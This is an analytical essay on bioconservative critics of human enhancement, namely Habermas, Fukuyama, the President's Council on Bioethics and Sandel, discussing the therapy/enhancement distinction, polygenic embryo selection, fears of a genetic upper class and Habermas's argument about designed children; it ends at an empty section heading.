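# Bioconservative critics of human enhancement on inequality, elites and human nature

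## The four works and the technology they were about

Human enhancement is the use of biomedical means to improve the capacities of healthy people, as opposed to preventing or curing disease. Athletes who take steroids and students who take stimulants before an exam already practice it. Genetics could also make it possible to enhance people before they are born, by choosing among embryos or changing an embryo's genes. In the early 2000s, several well-known thinkers, most of whom studied politics rather than medicine, argued against enhancement. They accepted medical treatment, including genetic treatment, but objected to using the same tools on healthy people, and their objections were more political and moral than about side effects.

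Most of the argument appears in four works. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher and sociologist, published the earliest in German in 2001, and the English translation, *The Future of Human Nature*, followed in 2003. He feared that a person whose genes someone else had selected could not see herself as the author of her own life and the equal of everyone else. Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, published *Our Posthuman Future* in 2002. He feared most that biotechnology would alter human nature and so remove the basis of equal rights, a set of shared human qualities he called Factor X.

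The President's Council on Bioethics, an advisory body led by the physician Leon Kass, published *Beyond Therapy*, a report to George W. Bush, in October 2003. Its members feared most that people would use technology to get better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls, and that getting them this way would undermine what people had wanted in the first place. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, published *The Case Against Perfection* as a book in 2007. He objected to the drive to master nature, which he thought would destroy people's sense that their talents are partly a gift.

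### How the works are connected

Fukuyama and Sandel both sat on the Council, which devoted twenty-two public sessions of ninety minutes each to the subject. Sandel (2002) wrote *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, a short discussion paper, for the December 2002 meeting. He set aside the familiar objections about safety, fairness and the destruction of embryos, and asked what would still be troubling if steroids were safe and every player could have them. His answer was "hyper-agency", the ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to suit human purposes. A month later the chairman, Kass (2003), replied in part with *Beyond Therapy*, a lecture whose main title and much of whose text the Council kept for its report.

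The Council's report credits the word "hyper-agency" to an unnamed member. It then repeats, almost word for word, Sandel's account of giftedness, which holds that "our talents and powers are not wholly our own doing". Sandel (2004) expanded the paper into *The Case Against Perfection*, an essay for *The Atlantic Monthly*, and three years later he expanded the essay into the book. Yuval Levin, a former Council staff member, traced this history in *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement* in *The New York Sun* and found it strange that Sandel never directs his readers to the Council's report.

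Given this history, the warnings against mastery from the Council and Sandel are one man's argument appearing twice and should not be counted as two independent judgments. Kass warns in the preface to the Council's report that not every member shared every concern in it. The members also wrote that they were condemning neither biotechnology nor the wish for self-improvement.

Habermas worked apart from all this. His main text was a lecture he gave at Marburg in 2001, when Germans were arguing over whether to allow research on embryonic stem cells and genetic testing of embryos before implantation. German law protected embryos far more strictly than American law did. Habermas had also quarrelled publicly with the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, whose remarks on genetic breeding had caused controversy in the German press. Jon Turney, who reviewed the translation for Times Higher Education (*Will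 we be the authors of our lives?*, 2003), heard echoes of Fukuyama in it but noted that the framework was quite different. Fukuyama starts from a theory of human nature, while Habermas starts from his own theory of communication, on which people can argue about morals only if each can speak as herself. Because their starting points differ, any agreement between them is better evidence that they have identified something real.

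### The label "bioconservative"

Opponents of these authors often call them bioconservatives, meaning people who would restrict or discourage enhancement. The word is common among transhumanists, who think people should be free to enhance themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, applied it to Kass and Fukuyama. The label fits Kass reasonably well, because he was a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, while he chaired the Council.

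The label fits the other two, Habermas and Sandel, only loosely. Habermas came out of the Frankfurt School, a neo-Marxist circle of social theorists, according to ArtReview's obituary, *Jürgen Habermas, philosopher famed for and within the public sphere, 1929–2026* (2026). (He died on March 14, 2026, at 96, according to Moulson's Associated Press report, *Influential German philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026).) Levin conceded in The New York Sun that Sandel "is no conservative", and Sandel closed his book by defending stem cell research on embryos, which most American conservatives opposed. A reviewer in Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) also pointed out that Sandel does not explicitly call for a ban on enhancement. Levin nonetheless thought Sandel's preference for reverence over dominion was deeply conservative. The label seems best read as describing an attitude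 toward what nature has given people, and it is a poor guide to how someone votes.

### Therapy, enhancement and the short but healthy child

All four works rely on a distinction between therapy and enhancement. Therapy treats a disease or impairment to restore a person's health. Enhancement alters the normal workings of a body or mind. Some cases are easy to classify. The hormone erythropoietin stimulates red blood cell production. A doctor who gives it to an anemic kidney patient is practicing therapy, while a healthy cyclist who injects it before a race is enhancing himself.

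Growth hormone is a harder case. Some children are very short because their bodies make too little of it, and injections can restore them to something like ordinary height. Other children make plenty of the hormone but are short because their families are short, and the same drug offers them the same hope of a few more inches. According to *Distinguishing Therapy and Enhancement* (2002), a staff paper for an early meeting of the President's Council on Bioethics, the difference lies mostly in where the patient starts relative to a norm. Such norms shift with treatment. If doctors bring the shortest children up to the average, the average rises, and children who used to be of middling height are now short and can make the same claim to treatment.

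Doctors and regulators had already crossed the line while the Council was debating where it lay. Dov Fox, a former Council intern, described how this happened with human growth hormone in *Human Growth Hormone and the Measure of Man* (*The New Atlantis*, 2005). While the hormone was scarce, doctors kept it for children who could not make their own. Genetic engineering made it plentiful in the mid-1980s. By the mid-1990s two manufacturers, Genentech and Eli Lilly, could sell it for children whose shortness came with some other medical condition, and they wanted to sell it for healthy children too. In July 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies promote it for very short children with no illness, and Fox reports that parents were soon using it in record numbers. Many people regarded this as cosmetic treatment. In an interview with Religion & Ethics NewsWeekly (2007), Sandel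 foresaw "a kind of hormonal arms race", since the pursuit of a competitive edge has no natural stopping point.

Three months after the FDA's decision, the Council called the distinction between therapy and enhancement "finally inadequate to the moral analysis", although its staff had argued in 2002 that the line was worth finding in spite of the difficulties. Its members observed that successful therapies also enhance, and that most human capacities fall along a curve with no clear point where sickness ends. If being worse off than others justifies helping the child at the bottom, it also justifies helping the average child, who is worse off than those above. They added that the line sorts cases badly even where it is clear. Taking a drug to concentrate better is not wrong merely because no disease calls for it, while restoring a sixty-year-old so that he can go on playing professional ice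 hockey might be a dubious use of medicine. They proposed to ask directly which uses of biotechnology are good and which are bad.

The Council's members gave up the distinction between therapy and enhancement in the first chapter of their report, but partly returned to it in the last. There, the doctor who heals is a servant of nature's own powers of recovery, and the bioengineer who goes further is nature's "aspiring master". If it is unclear whether a short, healthy child is a patient, it is also unclear whether the doctor treating him is servant or master. Sandel has the same difficulty. He praises stem cell research as repair of the given world and condemns the design of children as hubris, so he needs some way to tell repair from design. The distinction may still be useful in the many cases that are not borderline, but it cannot support a whole moral theory, and the Council agreed, at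 least on paper.

### What parents could choose in 2003, and what they can choose now

The Council divided the genetic options into three kinds. Parents could screen out, by testing a fetus and aborting it if it carried a disorder. They could choose in, by making several embryos through in vitro fertilization (IVF), testing them, and implanting the one whose genes they preferred, which is now usually called embryo selection. Or they could one day "fix up" an embryo by changing its genes, a germline modification that descendants can inherit.

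The Council dismissed fixing up, saying that genetically engineered "designer babies" were "not in the offing". It argued that most traits parents care about depend on many genes and on upbringing, that inserted genes might land in the wrong place and cause cancer, and that one gene often affects several traits. It did allow that scientists elsewhere, "for example, China", might try it with fewer scruples. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with the gene-cutting tool CRISPR, in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His aim is also hard to classify as therapy or enhancement, since the girls had no disease and he was trying to give them a protection most people lack.

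Embryo editing faces legal as well as biological obstacles. Most countries with a rule on the matter forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has used the laws that fund the FDA, beginning with the one for 2016, to stop the agency from considering applications to try it. Start-ups such as Manhattan Genomics and Preventive nevertheless announced in 2025 that they would work on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), which surveyed the field in May, described companies selling embryo selection and mentioned editing only as something some futurists hope to combine with artificial wombs and eggs grown in the laboratory.

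The Council had been more careful here. It thought embryo selection could not "be easily dismissed", but saw an obstacle in the number of embryos required. If a desired trait required particular variants of just seven genes, each with two forms, parents would need on average 2⁷, or 128, embryos to find one with the full set. At the time, a typical IVF cycle produced twelve to fifteen eggs, of which about half grew far enough to test.

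Today's firms avoid this problem by not looking for a full set. Geneticists compare the DNA of very large numbers of adults and estimate how strongly each of many variants is associated with a trait such as height. A laboratory then reads an embryo's DNA and adds up the estimates for its variants into a polygenic score, and the parents pick the highest-scoring of their embryos. NPR described three American firms that sell such scores. Orchid Health reports only disease risks. Herasight adds predictions of height, body mass, longevity and IQ. Nucleus Genomics also offers predictions of eye color, hair color, baldness, acne and left-handedness.

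How much can this gain? In the simplest model the expected advantage of the best embryo over the average one is

gain ≈ *i* × *σ* × √(*R*²/2)

where *σ* is the trait's standard deviation (15 points for IQ), *R*² is the share of the variation among people that the score accounts for, and *i* is how far the best of *n* random draws usually lies above the mean, in standard deviations. The division by two reflects the fact that siblings differ genetically by less than strangers do. With five embryos *i* is about 1.16. If a score accounts for a tenth of the variation in IQ, choosing the best of five gains about 4 points. Ten embryos would bring roughly 5. Even the Council's 128 would bring only about 9, and all of this assumes that the chosen embryo implants and becomes a child, which many do not.

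Independent estimates are similar in size. Researchers who assessed the technology as they would any medical screening test reported in the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* that modeling shows gains of perhaps a few IQ points and 1 to 3 centimeters of height. It will be decades before anyone can check the predictions about diseases of old age. The scores also come from people now in their fifties and sixties, who grew up in very different conditions from those a child born today will experience.

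These are averages, and any one child may fall far from them. Herasight's own *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* illustrates this with height. With no other information about a man, the 95 percent range for his height spans about 12 inches. A strong score, one that accounts for half the variation, narrows the range to about 8 inches. Parents who choose the taller-scoring of two embryos may well get the shorter child. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* applies Herasight's longevity index to a set of twenty embryos and reports a gain of 1.66 years of healthy life for the healthiest. Herasight gives a range of 1 to 4 years for most customers.

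Neither the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics nor the main American society for reproductive medicine thinks the scores are reliable enough to use. Susan Klugman, a past president of the College, told NPR that parents choosing for one trait might unknowingly also be choosing a disease. The companies answer that they have validated their scores carefully and that people once condemned IVF too. On IQ, the doubters have the stronger case for now, because even if a score works as the companies claim, choosing an embryo with it raises IQ on average by less than most parents probably imagine.

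The small gains from embryo selection weaken some of the fears of 2002 and 2003 more than others. A few IQ points will not create a genetic upper class, which would still require techniques nobody has. Habermas and Sandel objected to the choosing itself, so their objection already applies to a couple who rank their embryos by predicted IQ, whether or not the prediction comes true.

Few couples have had their embryos scored. The companies told NPR they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies had been born as a result. Price is one reason so few couples have done it. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *'You Can Even Name Your Embryo'* reported that Nucleus launched its ranking service at $5,999. Screening can cost as much as $50,000. Parents must also pay for IVF, which is physically hard on the woman. A single cycle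 costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Live Science (2026), and Medicaid, the public insurance program for low-income Americans, does not cover it.

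## Equal rights and a genetic upper class

At prices like these, any genetic technology will reach wealthy parents first. Fukuyama thought this could eventually end political equality. Rich parents already buy better schools and doctors for their children, and nobody thinks this entitles those children to more votes. He thought genes were different because equal rights depend on a fact about human biology that parents would be able to change.

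Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future*, spread the argument over several chapters. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People have equal rights because they are alike in some essential respect.
2. That likeness is largely genetic, so technology can alter it.
3. Successful parents will buy enhancement first and use it to build their social advantages into their children's genes.
4. Chance, which now scatters talent across the social classes, will stop doing so.
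5. People will then differ by nature, in recognizable groups, and the case for equal rights will fail.

### From human nature to rights

Fukuyama took his central image from Thomas Jefferson. Ten days before he died in 1826, Jefferson wrote that most people are not born with saddles on their backs, "nor a favored few booted and spurred" to ride them. In the opening chapter of *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama treats Jefferson's statement as an empirical observation and asks what will happen to political rights once we can breed some people with saddles and others with spurs.

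Fukuyama called this likeness Factor X. It is what should remain when a person's skin color, looks, class, sex, culture and even natural talents are taken away, and it entitles her to a minimum of respect. He thought it includes reason, language, moral choice, sociability, consciousness and emotion, and exists only when these qualities come together in a whole person. In his view, every human being inherits the genetic endowment to become such a whole.

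This account relies on his definition of human nature as the behavior and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from genes rather than the environment. He means "typical" statistically. People's heights vary widely, and better diets have raised the average, but human heights still cluster around a different point from those of chimpanzees. Similarly, a few kangaroos are presumably born without pouches, but pouches are still typical of kangaroos.

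Fukuyama gave emotions special weight. He borrowed a thought experiment from the political theorist Robert McShea, in which you meet two talking creatures on a desert island, one with a lion's body and human emotions and the other with a human body and a lion's emotions. Most of us would rather befriend the first. His explanation was that emotions give people their wants, fears and purposes, and through these their values. People who share a range of emotions can therefore understand one another's moral claims, even across cultures. If one group altered that range, for example by removing aggression or grief, it might no longer share everyone else's values. Fukuyama expected drugs to make such changes possible well before genetic engineering did.

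Fukuyama's best evidence that rights depend on observed similarity between people is the history of the vote. At the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Fukuyama (2002) said that Americans in 1776 denied political rights to women and Black people because they thought these groups lacked the necessary intelligence or emotional character. Both groups gained these rights as people learned that this was false. This history suggests that beliefs about biology affect who gets rights, but it is weaker evidence that they should.

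### How an upper class could form

The best-known picture of a society divided by genes came from Lee Silver, a Princeton geneticist enthusiastic about reproductive technology. *It's not the meek who will inherit* (Silver, 1998) describes an imagined United States in 2350, where a tenth of the population, the GenRich, carry synthetic genes. They control the economy, the media and the knowledge industry, while the rest, the Naturals, work as laborers and low-paid service providers. GenRich parents press their children not to marry Naturals, and laboratories add new genes in every generation. Nine in ten mixed couples are already infertile, and scientists expect two separate species by the end of the millennium. The division came about without government planning, because many individual parents wanted their children to do well.

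Silver found this prospect horrifying. Fukuyama replied that Silver had no grounds to object if the GenRich gave themselves superior rights, because Silver had denied that nature contains any order worth protecting. This reply seems hasty, since Silver would not need a theory of human essence to object that the GenRich would be harming everyone else.

The scenario is also somewhat doubtful as a forecast. Clayton (2023), a literary scholar at Vanderbilt, argues that both the warnings against genetic enhancement and the hopeful predictions use the conventions of science fiction but are presented as nonfiction. Silver's percentages make his scenario vivid, but they are not estimates.

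The President's Council on Bioethics gave a simpler account that doesn't involve a new species. It pointed to three features of American society: existing inequalities of wealth and status, free markets in new technology, and a libertarian attitude toward private choices. The Council thought that these features, combined with expensive enhancements, would naturally lead to a biotechnologically improved "aristocracy" unless something new intervened.

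The Council then gave the other side. New technologies usually get cheaper, as refrigerators, cell phones, antibiotics and vaccines all did. The gap between rich and poor may grow even while the poor gain a great deal compared with where they were before. The average American, its members observed, lives a longer and more comfortable life than many a duke did a few centuries ago. (They also doubted that unequal access was the deepest problem with enhancement.)

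How reassuring this is depends on what the enhancement is for. A poor child who gets a gene that protects against heart disease is better off no matter how healthy the rich are. Positions of power are different because their number is fixed. Fukuyama made this point about Harvard, where a child who got in through gene therapy would displace another, and cleverer applicants would not create more places. The same is true of seats in a legislature.

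Embryo editing also has a timing problem that phones do not. Someone who could not afford a phone in 1995 could buy one in 2005, but someone whose parents could not afford to edit their embryo stays unedited for life. Falling prices would instead help the next generation of poor children. If prices fell quickly and the technology then stopped improving, the genetic upper class would last a generation or two. If rich parents could always buy a newer version, that class might last much longer.

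### What happens to an advantage over three generations

Fukuyama called the genetic lottery "profoundly egalitarian" because everyone has to play in it. Rich and successful parents cannot be sure of passing on the talents that made them so, and he quoted the old saying "Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three generations." The children of exceptional parents tend to be less exceptional than their parents, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean.

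A simple example shows how much work chance really does. Suppose the heritability of IQ is 0.5, which means that genetic differences account for half of the variation among people. (Fukuyama put the consensus among psychologists at 40 to 50 percent.) Then, if upbringing adds nothing,

child's expected advantage = heritability × parents' average advantage

Parents who average 30 points above the mean can expect a child 0.5 × 30 = 15 points above it. The rest of their advantage came from circumstances they cannot pass on through their genes. Individual children would vary widely around that expected score, and in this model about one in seven would fall below the population average. Fukuyama told the Carnegie Council that a tycoon's son has "about an equal chance" of being a good-for-nothing, which seems too high an estimate if both parents are this far above the mean.

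The drop from 30 to 15 also happens only once. The children's 15 points are, on average, genetic. If they marry people with the same genetic advantage, their own children will also average 15. The advantage shrinks further only if family members marry outsiders, in which case it falls to 7.5 points in the next generation and 3.75 in the one after.

Now suppose a clinic can make edits worth 10 IQ points, that it changes both copies of each gene, and that the effects add up. A child receives one copy of each gene from each parent. If only one parent has the edits, the child gets half the benefit, or 5 points. That child has a one-half chance of passing on each edit, so a grandchild whose other parent is unedited gets 2.5 points on average.

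| | Every partner is unedited | Every partner has the same edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edited person | 10 | 10 |
| Child | 5 | 10 |
| Grandchild | 2.5 | 10 |
| Great-grandchild | 1.25 | 10 |

The right-hand column supports Fukuyama. Edits are entirely genetic, so edited couples pass them on in full. The left-hand column counts against another of his images, in which genetic modification is a tattoo that a child must hand down to all her descendants. After a few marriages to outsiders, most of those descendants would carry few or none of the edits. The example also favors the technology by assuming that the effects of edits add up neatly. They might not, because complex behavior probably comes from many genes that interact with each other and with the environment, as Fukuyama himself accepted, according to a review in The American Prospect.

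A lasting caste would therefore need its members to marry only one another or to buy new edits in each generation. Silver's GenRich do both. Fukuyama rightly observed that successful people already tend to marry each other, but plenty of them marry someone less successful, and a caste could not last with many such marriages. It is easier to imagine a family returning to the clinic every generation. But then the family's advantage lasts because of its money, and governments already have ways to limit what money buys for children, such as taxing inheritances or paying for everyone to have the same service.

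### Does equality depend on likeness?

In 2004, Fukuyama returned to the question of whether a genetic upper class would mean the end of equal rights. *Foreign Policy* had asked eight thinkers to name the world's most dangerous idea. He chose transhumanism, wrote that its first victim might be equality, and asked what rights enhanced creatures would claim over those left behind.

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, replied in its article *Transhumanism* that political equality had never rested on biology. Tyranny and slavery were common when everyone was unenhanced. Liberal societies responded by making laws that apply equally to the brilliant and the stupid, and they could apply the same laws to the enhanced. Bailey also expected safe genetic engineering to reduce inequality in the long run, because it would give some children genes that others get by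 luck.

Bailey's history shows that biological likeness is not enough to secure equal rights. But Fukuyama claimed that equal rights cannot survive without it, and a history in which everyone was unenhanced cannot test that claim. Jefferson himself provides a better argument against Fukuyama. In an 1809 letter about the abilities of Black people, he wrote that talent, whatever its degree, is no measure of a person's rights. Isaac Newton understood more than other people did, but this did not make him "lord of the person or property of others". Jefferson went on owning slaves, but the principle is sound, and it also applies to people whose talents come from genes their parents bought.

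Fukuyama's own definitions support the same conclusion. He lists natural talents among the accidents of birth that have nothing to do with Factor X, so raising some people's IQ by ten points would not change Factor X in them or in anyone else. His argument works better against changes to the emotions, which he does include in Factor X. Bailey objected that people would not stop being human if engineers removed a gene for suicidal depression, since most people never feel such depression. That seems right about depression. The objection would be less reassuring if a whole class of people had lost the capacity for sympathy, although few parents would deliberately choose that for their children.

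Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, gave the most systematic version of Jefferson's point in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treated moral status as a threshold. Any being who can reason about what to do and answer for it to others is a person, and all persons have the same status, however far above the threshold they are. We already accept that very intelligent people have the same moral status as everyone else. Fukuyama's "bright red line" around humanity also looks like a threshold, and enhancement would not put anyone below it.

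Buchanan was more worried that if most people became far more capable, they might redesign work and public life to suit themselves. The unenhanced might then seem unfit to run their own affairs, much as children do now. The danger exists on Fukuyama's account too, because he defends denying children the vote on the ground that, as a group, they lack the abilities of a typical adult. If the typical adult changed enough, the same reasoning could exclude people who vote today.

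Fukuyama concedes that his theory seems to allow graded rights, because individuals have reason and conscience in different amounts. He resists this on practical grounds, since nobody agrees on the exact list of essential qualities and the people who measure them usually have an interest in the result. These are good reasons, and most would still hold in a society with enhanced people. One would weaken, however, because a clinic's records could show exactly who had the edits, whereas the old aristocracies could only assert that they had better blood.

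Critics have also doubted that a statistical norm can support human dignity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* describes a serious dispute over whether "human nature" refers to anything, partly because species are historical products of evolution. The philosopher of biology David Hull, whom Fukuyama quotes at length, asked why people must be essentially the same to have rights. Fukuyama answered that they need not be, but that to have *equal* rights they must be the same in one critical respect. He added that philosophers who claim to do without human nature usually rely on it without saying so, as John Rawls did when he appealed to a natural human tendency to return good for good.

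The reply to Hull is fair, but the appeal to statistics still fails because rights belong to individuals, including those far from the population average. Fukuyama covers infants by appealing to what they have the potential to become, but that does not help someone whose genes never gave her the potential for adult reasoning. In *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future', by Francis Fukuyama*, the podcaster Joseph Walker asks whether Fukuyama would have denied natural rights to Neanderthals. If Neanderthals could reason, suffer and keep promises, it would be strange to refuse them rights because they belonged to another species. And if they would have had rights, equality requires only shared capacities of the kind Buchanan describes, not a shared species nature.

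In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), Nick Bostrom treated the matter as a question of safety. He doubted that society would split into two camps. People would more likely be enhanced in different ways and to different degrees, and the least enhanced would overlap with the most gifted of the unenhanced. He also noted that the tallest 90 percent of the population could already gang up on the shortest 10 percent. They do not, which suggests that a well-organized society can hold together despite many possible alliances of the strong. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because a genetic upper class would have both wealth and ancestry in common, and these have organized people politically in a way that height never has. But Bostrom is right that a gap in ability does not lead to domination by itself.

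### A regulator, and the clinics abroad

Fukuyama wanted countries to act without waiting, by banning reproductive cloning and regulating most other techniques according to their use. Parents could screen embryos for cystic fibrosis, for example, but not for height or intelligence. He acknowledged that the line between therapy and enhancement is blurred, but argued that regulators routinely draw such lines, as American drug authorities do when they permit the stimulant Ritalin for attention disorders but forbid it for pleasure.

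Fukuyama thought the United States needed a new agency to regulate human enhancement. The FDA can reject a product only if it is unsafe or does not work, and an enhancement might be both safe and effective. The National Institutes of Health control only the research they pay for. The new agency would have authority over both public and private research, and would include people other than doctors and scientists. His model was Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Congress has not created such an agency. *Toward a More Communitarian Future?*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, found Fukuyama convincing about the dangers but less persuasive on how a liberal democracy should govern them.

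People can get around a national ban by travelling abroad. Silver had predicted that a clinic could operate as a small business anywhere, with equipment that anyone could buy. Fukuyama replied that no law is fully enforced, and that we don't make murder legal just because some murderers get away. He told the Carnegie Council that a ban on cloning would be like the ban on incest, which would still serve its purpose if another country allowed siblings to marry. He also pointed to South Korea, where 122 boys were born for every 100 girls in the early 1990s because parents were aborting girls. After the government began to enforce its existing laws, the ratio moved back toward normal.

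Fukuyama's comparison with incest fits his argument poorly. A couple who marry abroad gain no power over anyone at home, whereas the children of couples who visit a foreign clinic might. The people who can afford to go are also the elite he worried about. A national ban could keep enhancement from the middle class while the richest families continued to use it.

Still, the inheritance example suggests that a ban some people evade might be good enough, because it would probably do quite a lot to prevent a caste, though little about individual advantages. If only a few thousand families secretly used foreign clinics, their children would mostly marry unedited people, and the advantage would halve with each such marriage. The families could return to the clinics every generation, but they would have trouble becoming a class that has its own customs and marries within itself.

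### Would an enhanced elite rule badly?

Fukuyama wrote far more about how enhanced people would regard everyone else than about how they would govern. He feared that people whose parents had chosen their genes would feel less lucky than successful people do now, and so have less sympathy for the unlucky. They might come to think of themselves as aristocrats whose status, unlike that of the old aristocrats, was based on nature rather than convention. These guesses about psychology are plausible, but he offered no evidence for them.

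He also assumed that the enhanced would end up in charge. Democracy Paradox (2019), a blog on political theory, questions his assumption that exceptionally smart children would be natural leaders. Voters do not reliably choose the smartest candidate, and a high IQ does not guarantee good judgment. But if enhancement did improve judgment, an enhanced government might be more competent than ours, a possibility that *Our Posthuman Future* does not rule out.

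A genetic upper class would more plausibly govern badly because the unenhanced had lost the vote. Their rulers, however clever or kind, would then have little reason to consider their interests. John Stuart Mill used this argument in the nineteenth century to support wider suffrage, and it does not depend on any assumption about genes. But it applies only if the unenhanced lose the vote, and Fukuyama did not expect people to give it up quietly. He predicted that rising genetic inequality would bring citizens into the streets, some with guns and bombs, to demand either a ban on enhancement or a state program to enhance the children of the poor. He said it was impossible to know whether the result would be genetic inequality or genetic equality.

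## Children designed by their parents

Fukuyama thought voters might demand a state enhancement program. If it enhanced poor children as well as rich ones, there would be no genetic upper class, but Habermas would have objected just as strongly. He feared the power of parents over the children they design, and rich children are at least as exposed to that power as poor ones.

Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, argued against liberal eugenics, the policy of leaving genetic choices about children to parents and the market while the state stays neutral. Its supporters contrast it with the older, authoritarian eugenics, in which the state decided what sort of citizens it wanted. They also compare choosing a child's genes to hiring tutors or sending the child to training camps, which parents may already do. Habermas thought this comparison was wrong, and he devoted much of his argument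 to explaining why.

### Why he needed an ethics of the species

Habermas distinguished moral questions from ethical ones. Moral questions are about justice, and he thought people could in principle settle them by finding rules that are equally good for everyone. Ethical questions are about who a person or a community wants to be, and reasonable people answer them differently. A country's attitude to nuclear energy, for example, depends partly on how its people rank safety against prosperity. He thought a liberal state should enforce justice but stay neutral between ways of life.

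Genetic enhancement did not fit either of Habermas's categories, the moral or the ethical. He thought that an early embryo deserved some protection but did not yet have the rights of a person, so parents who redesign one violate nobody's rights. He therefore could not raise a moral objection in his strict sense. An ordinary ethical objection would persuade only people who already shared a particular way of life.

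He therefore proposed an ethics of the species, which concerns how human beings in every culture understand themselves as human. He thought morality works only among people who regard themselves as the authors of their own lives and as one another's equals. If technology eroded this self-understanding, people might stop caring about moral reasons altogether. No moral argument could then persuade them to care again, because moral arguments move only people who already care about moral reasons.

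Habermas admitted that the considerations behind this solution lack the force of strict moral reasons and that people would go on disagreeing about them. The philosopher Rainer Forst tried to persuade him that the step was unnecessary. The solution also makes a legal ban harder to justify, since parents who want to enhance their children could complain that the state was imposing someone else's ethics on them. His best answer is that a neutral state depends on citizens who see one another as free and equal, but this helps only if enhancement would damage how people see themselves.

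### The grown and the made

Habermas observed that in everyday life people treat things that grow differently from things they make. An engineer imposes a plan on passive material, while a farmer, a doctor or even a traditional breeder has to work with an organism that regulates itself. The closer the organism is to us, the more this care resembles respect. Genetic design would bring something like the engineer's attitude to a human embryo.

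Habermas thought that a person normally lives as her body and only sometimes regards it as a thing she has. But he thought an adolescent who learns that her parents designed part of her might start to see her body as they did, as a product. This could happen even if the genes had little effect on her character, because it depends on her knowing about the design and the intention behind it. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, therefore defends him against the common charge of genetic determinism.

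In *Liberal Eugenics and Human Nature*, Fenton (2006) objects that the natural and the artificial lie on a continuum. If everything people do is artificial, then so are cooking and raising children, and no point on the continuum marks where wrongdoing starts. She adds that human nature changes, so our present understanding of ourselves deserves no special protection.

Fenton's first objection would be strong against someone who thought that natural things are good because they are natural, but Habermas denied thinking this in his January 2002 postscript. He said that his criticism did not assume any natural or holy order, and that it would no longer apply if the designed person could painlessly undo the change or had chosen it for herself. He objected to one person making an irrevocable decision about another. The part of our present self-understanding he wanted to keep was the belief that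 people are free and equal. Fenton seems to want to keep it too, since she relies on human rights later in her argument.

### An intention the child cannot answer

Habermas stressed that parents shape their children largely by communicating with them. A child can argue and refuse, and when she is older she can decide which of her parents' expectations to keep. He thought psychoanalysis could resolve even neurotic fixations. Parents who choose a child's genes also express an expectation, but the genetic program is "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". A daughter who shares their aim has no problem, but one who rejects it cannot revise their contribution as co-authors of her life, and Habermas thought this would leave her only "fatalism and resentment".

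Sandel thought that arguments from autonomy overlook the fact that no child chooses her own genes. Without a designing parent, he wrote in The Atlantic (2004), she is at the mercy of the genetic lottery. Habermas never denied this fact. He thought it matters whether a person's limits come from chance or from somebody's will, and most of us do feel the difference. A woman who misses a train because of snow is in a different position from one who misses it because her brother hid her ticket. But the second woman, though she has a grievance against her brother, is still free to decide what to do with her afternoon. Habermas needed to show that the designed daughter has lost some of her freedom as well as gained a grievance.

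*Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (Pugh, 2014) distinguishes two arguments in Habermas that critics have often treated as one. The first is that the child will feel unable to do what she wants, because she carries her parents' expectations in her own body. The second concerns birth, or "natality", a term Habermas took from Hannah Arendt. He argues that family and language form each of us, and that to see herself as more than their product, a person needs something about herself that no one else put there. The body she was born with provides this, but if her parents designed part of it, other people's purposes had already shaped her before birth.

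Pugh replies that other people influence us before birth anyway. A pregnant woman's diet affects her child, and some parents play music to a fetus hoping to stimulate it, yet nobody thinks this prevents these children from being authors of their own lives. One might add that an edited child would still get nearly all of her genes by chance. I think the argument from birth is the weaker of the two, because it makes a person's sense of freedom depend on having origins that no one else influenced, and nobody has such origins.

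### Persons of equal birth

Habermas's claim about symmetry applies even to a daughter who is happy with her genes. He thought that among equals no one may depend permanently on another person. Children outgrow their dependence on their parents, and although they will always owe their parents their existence, that debt does not determine what they are like. A designer determines part of what the child is like, and the child can never change places with the designer because, as Habermas wrote, the product cannot "draw up a design for its designer". The two are then no longer persons "of equal birth".

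Designing children gives one generation power over the next. Habermas quoted the philosopher Hans Jonas, who described the other side of this power as "the future bondage of the living to the dead". In Silver's imagined America, the GenRich run the country and the Naturals are at the bottom. On Habermas's account, though, the GenRich are the ones who have lost something, because unlike the Naturals they were designed. The poor can also outvote a ruling class or rebel against it, but no one can undo a decision that her parents made before she was born.

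Fenton answers that parents and children have never been equals, and that human rights exist to bridge such inequalities without removing them. A designed person who can still say no can address her parents as a moral equal. Habermas conceded part of this in the postscript. He agreed with the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher that other people would not necessarily have trouble accepting designed children as equals. He feared a "self-devaluation", in which the designed person could not fully believe in the status others gave her.

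On this reading, the harm is psychological, and Habermas had no evidence that it would occur. If he meant instead that a one-way decision is enough to destroy equality, his argument would also apply to ordinary parenting. Parents choose their daughter's first language and she cannot choose theirs, but this does not make her their inferior.

He also considered whether a democratic vote could repair the asymmetry. If the public decided which enhancements to allow, a designed person could later see herself as one of the citizens behind the law. Habermas thought that a law imposing genetic goals on everyone, beyond preventing evils that all agree on, would invade citizens' private lives, while a law that merely permitted enhancement would still leave each choice, and the responsibility for it, with the parents. This reasoning is also an argument against a compulsory program to enhance the poor,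 which might solve Fukuyama's problem but would make Habermas's worse.

### What the child would have agreed to

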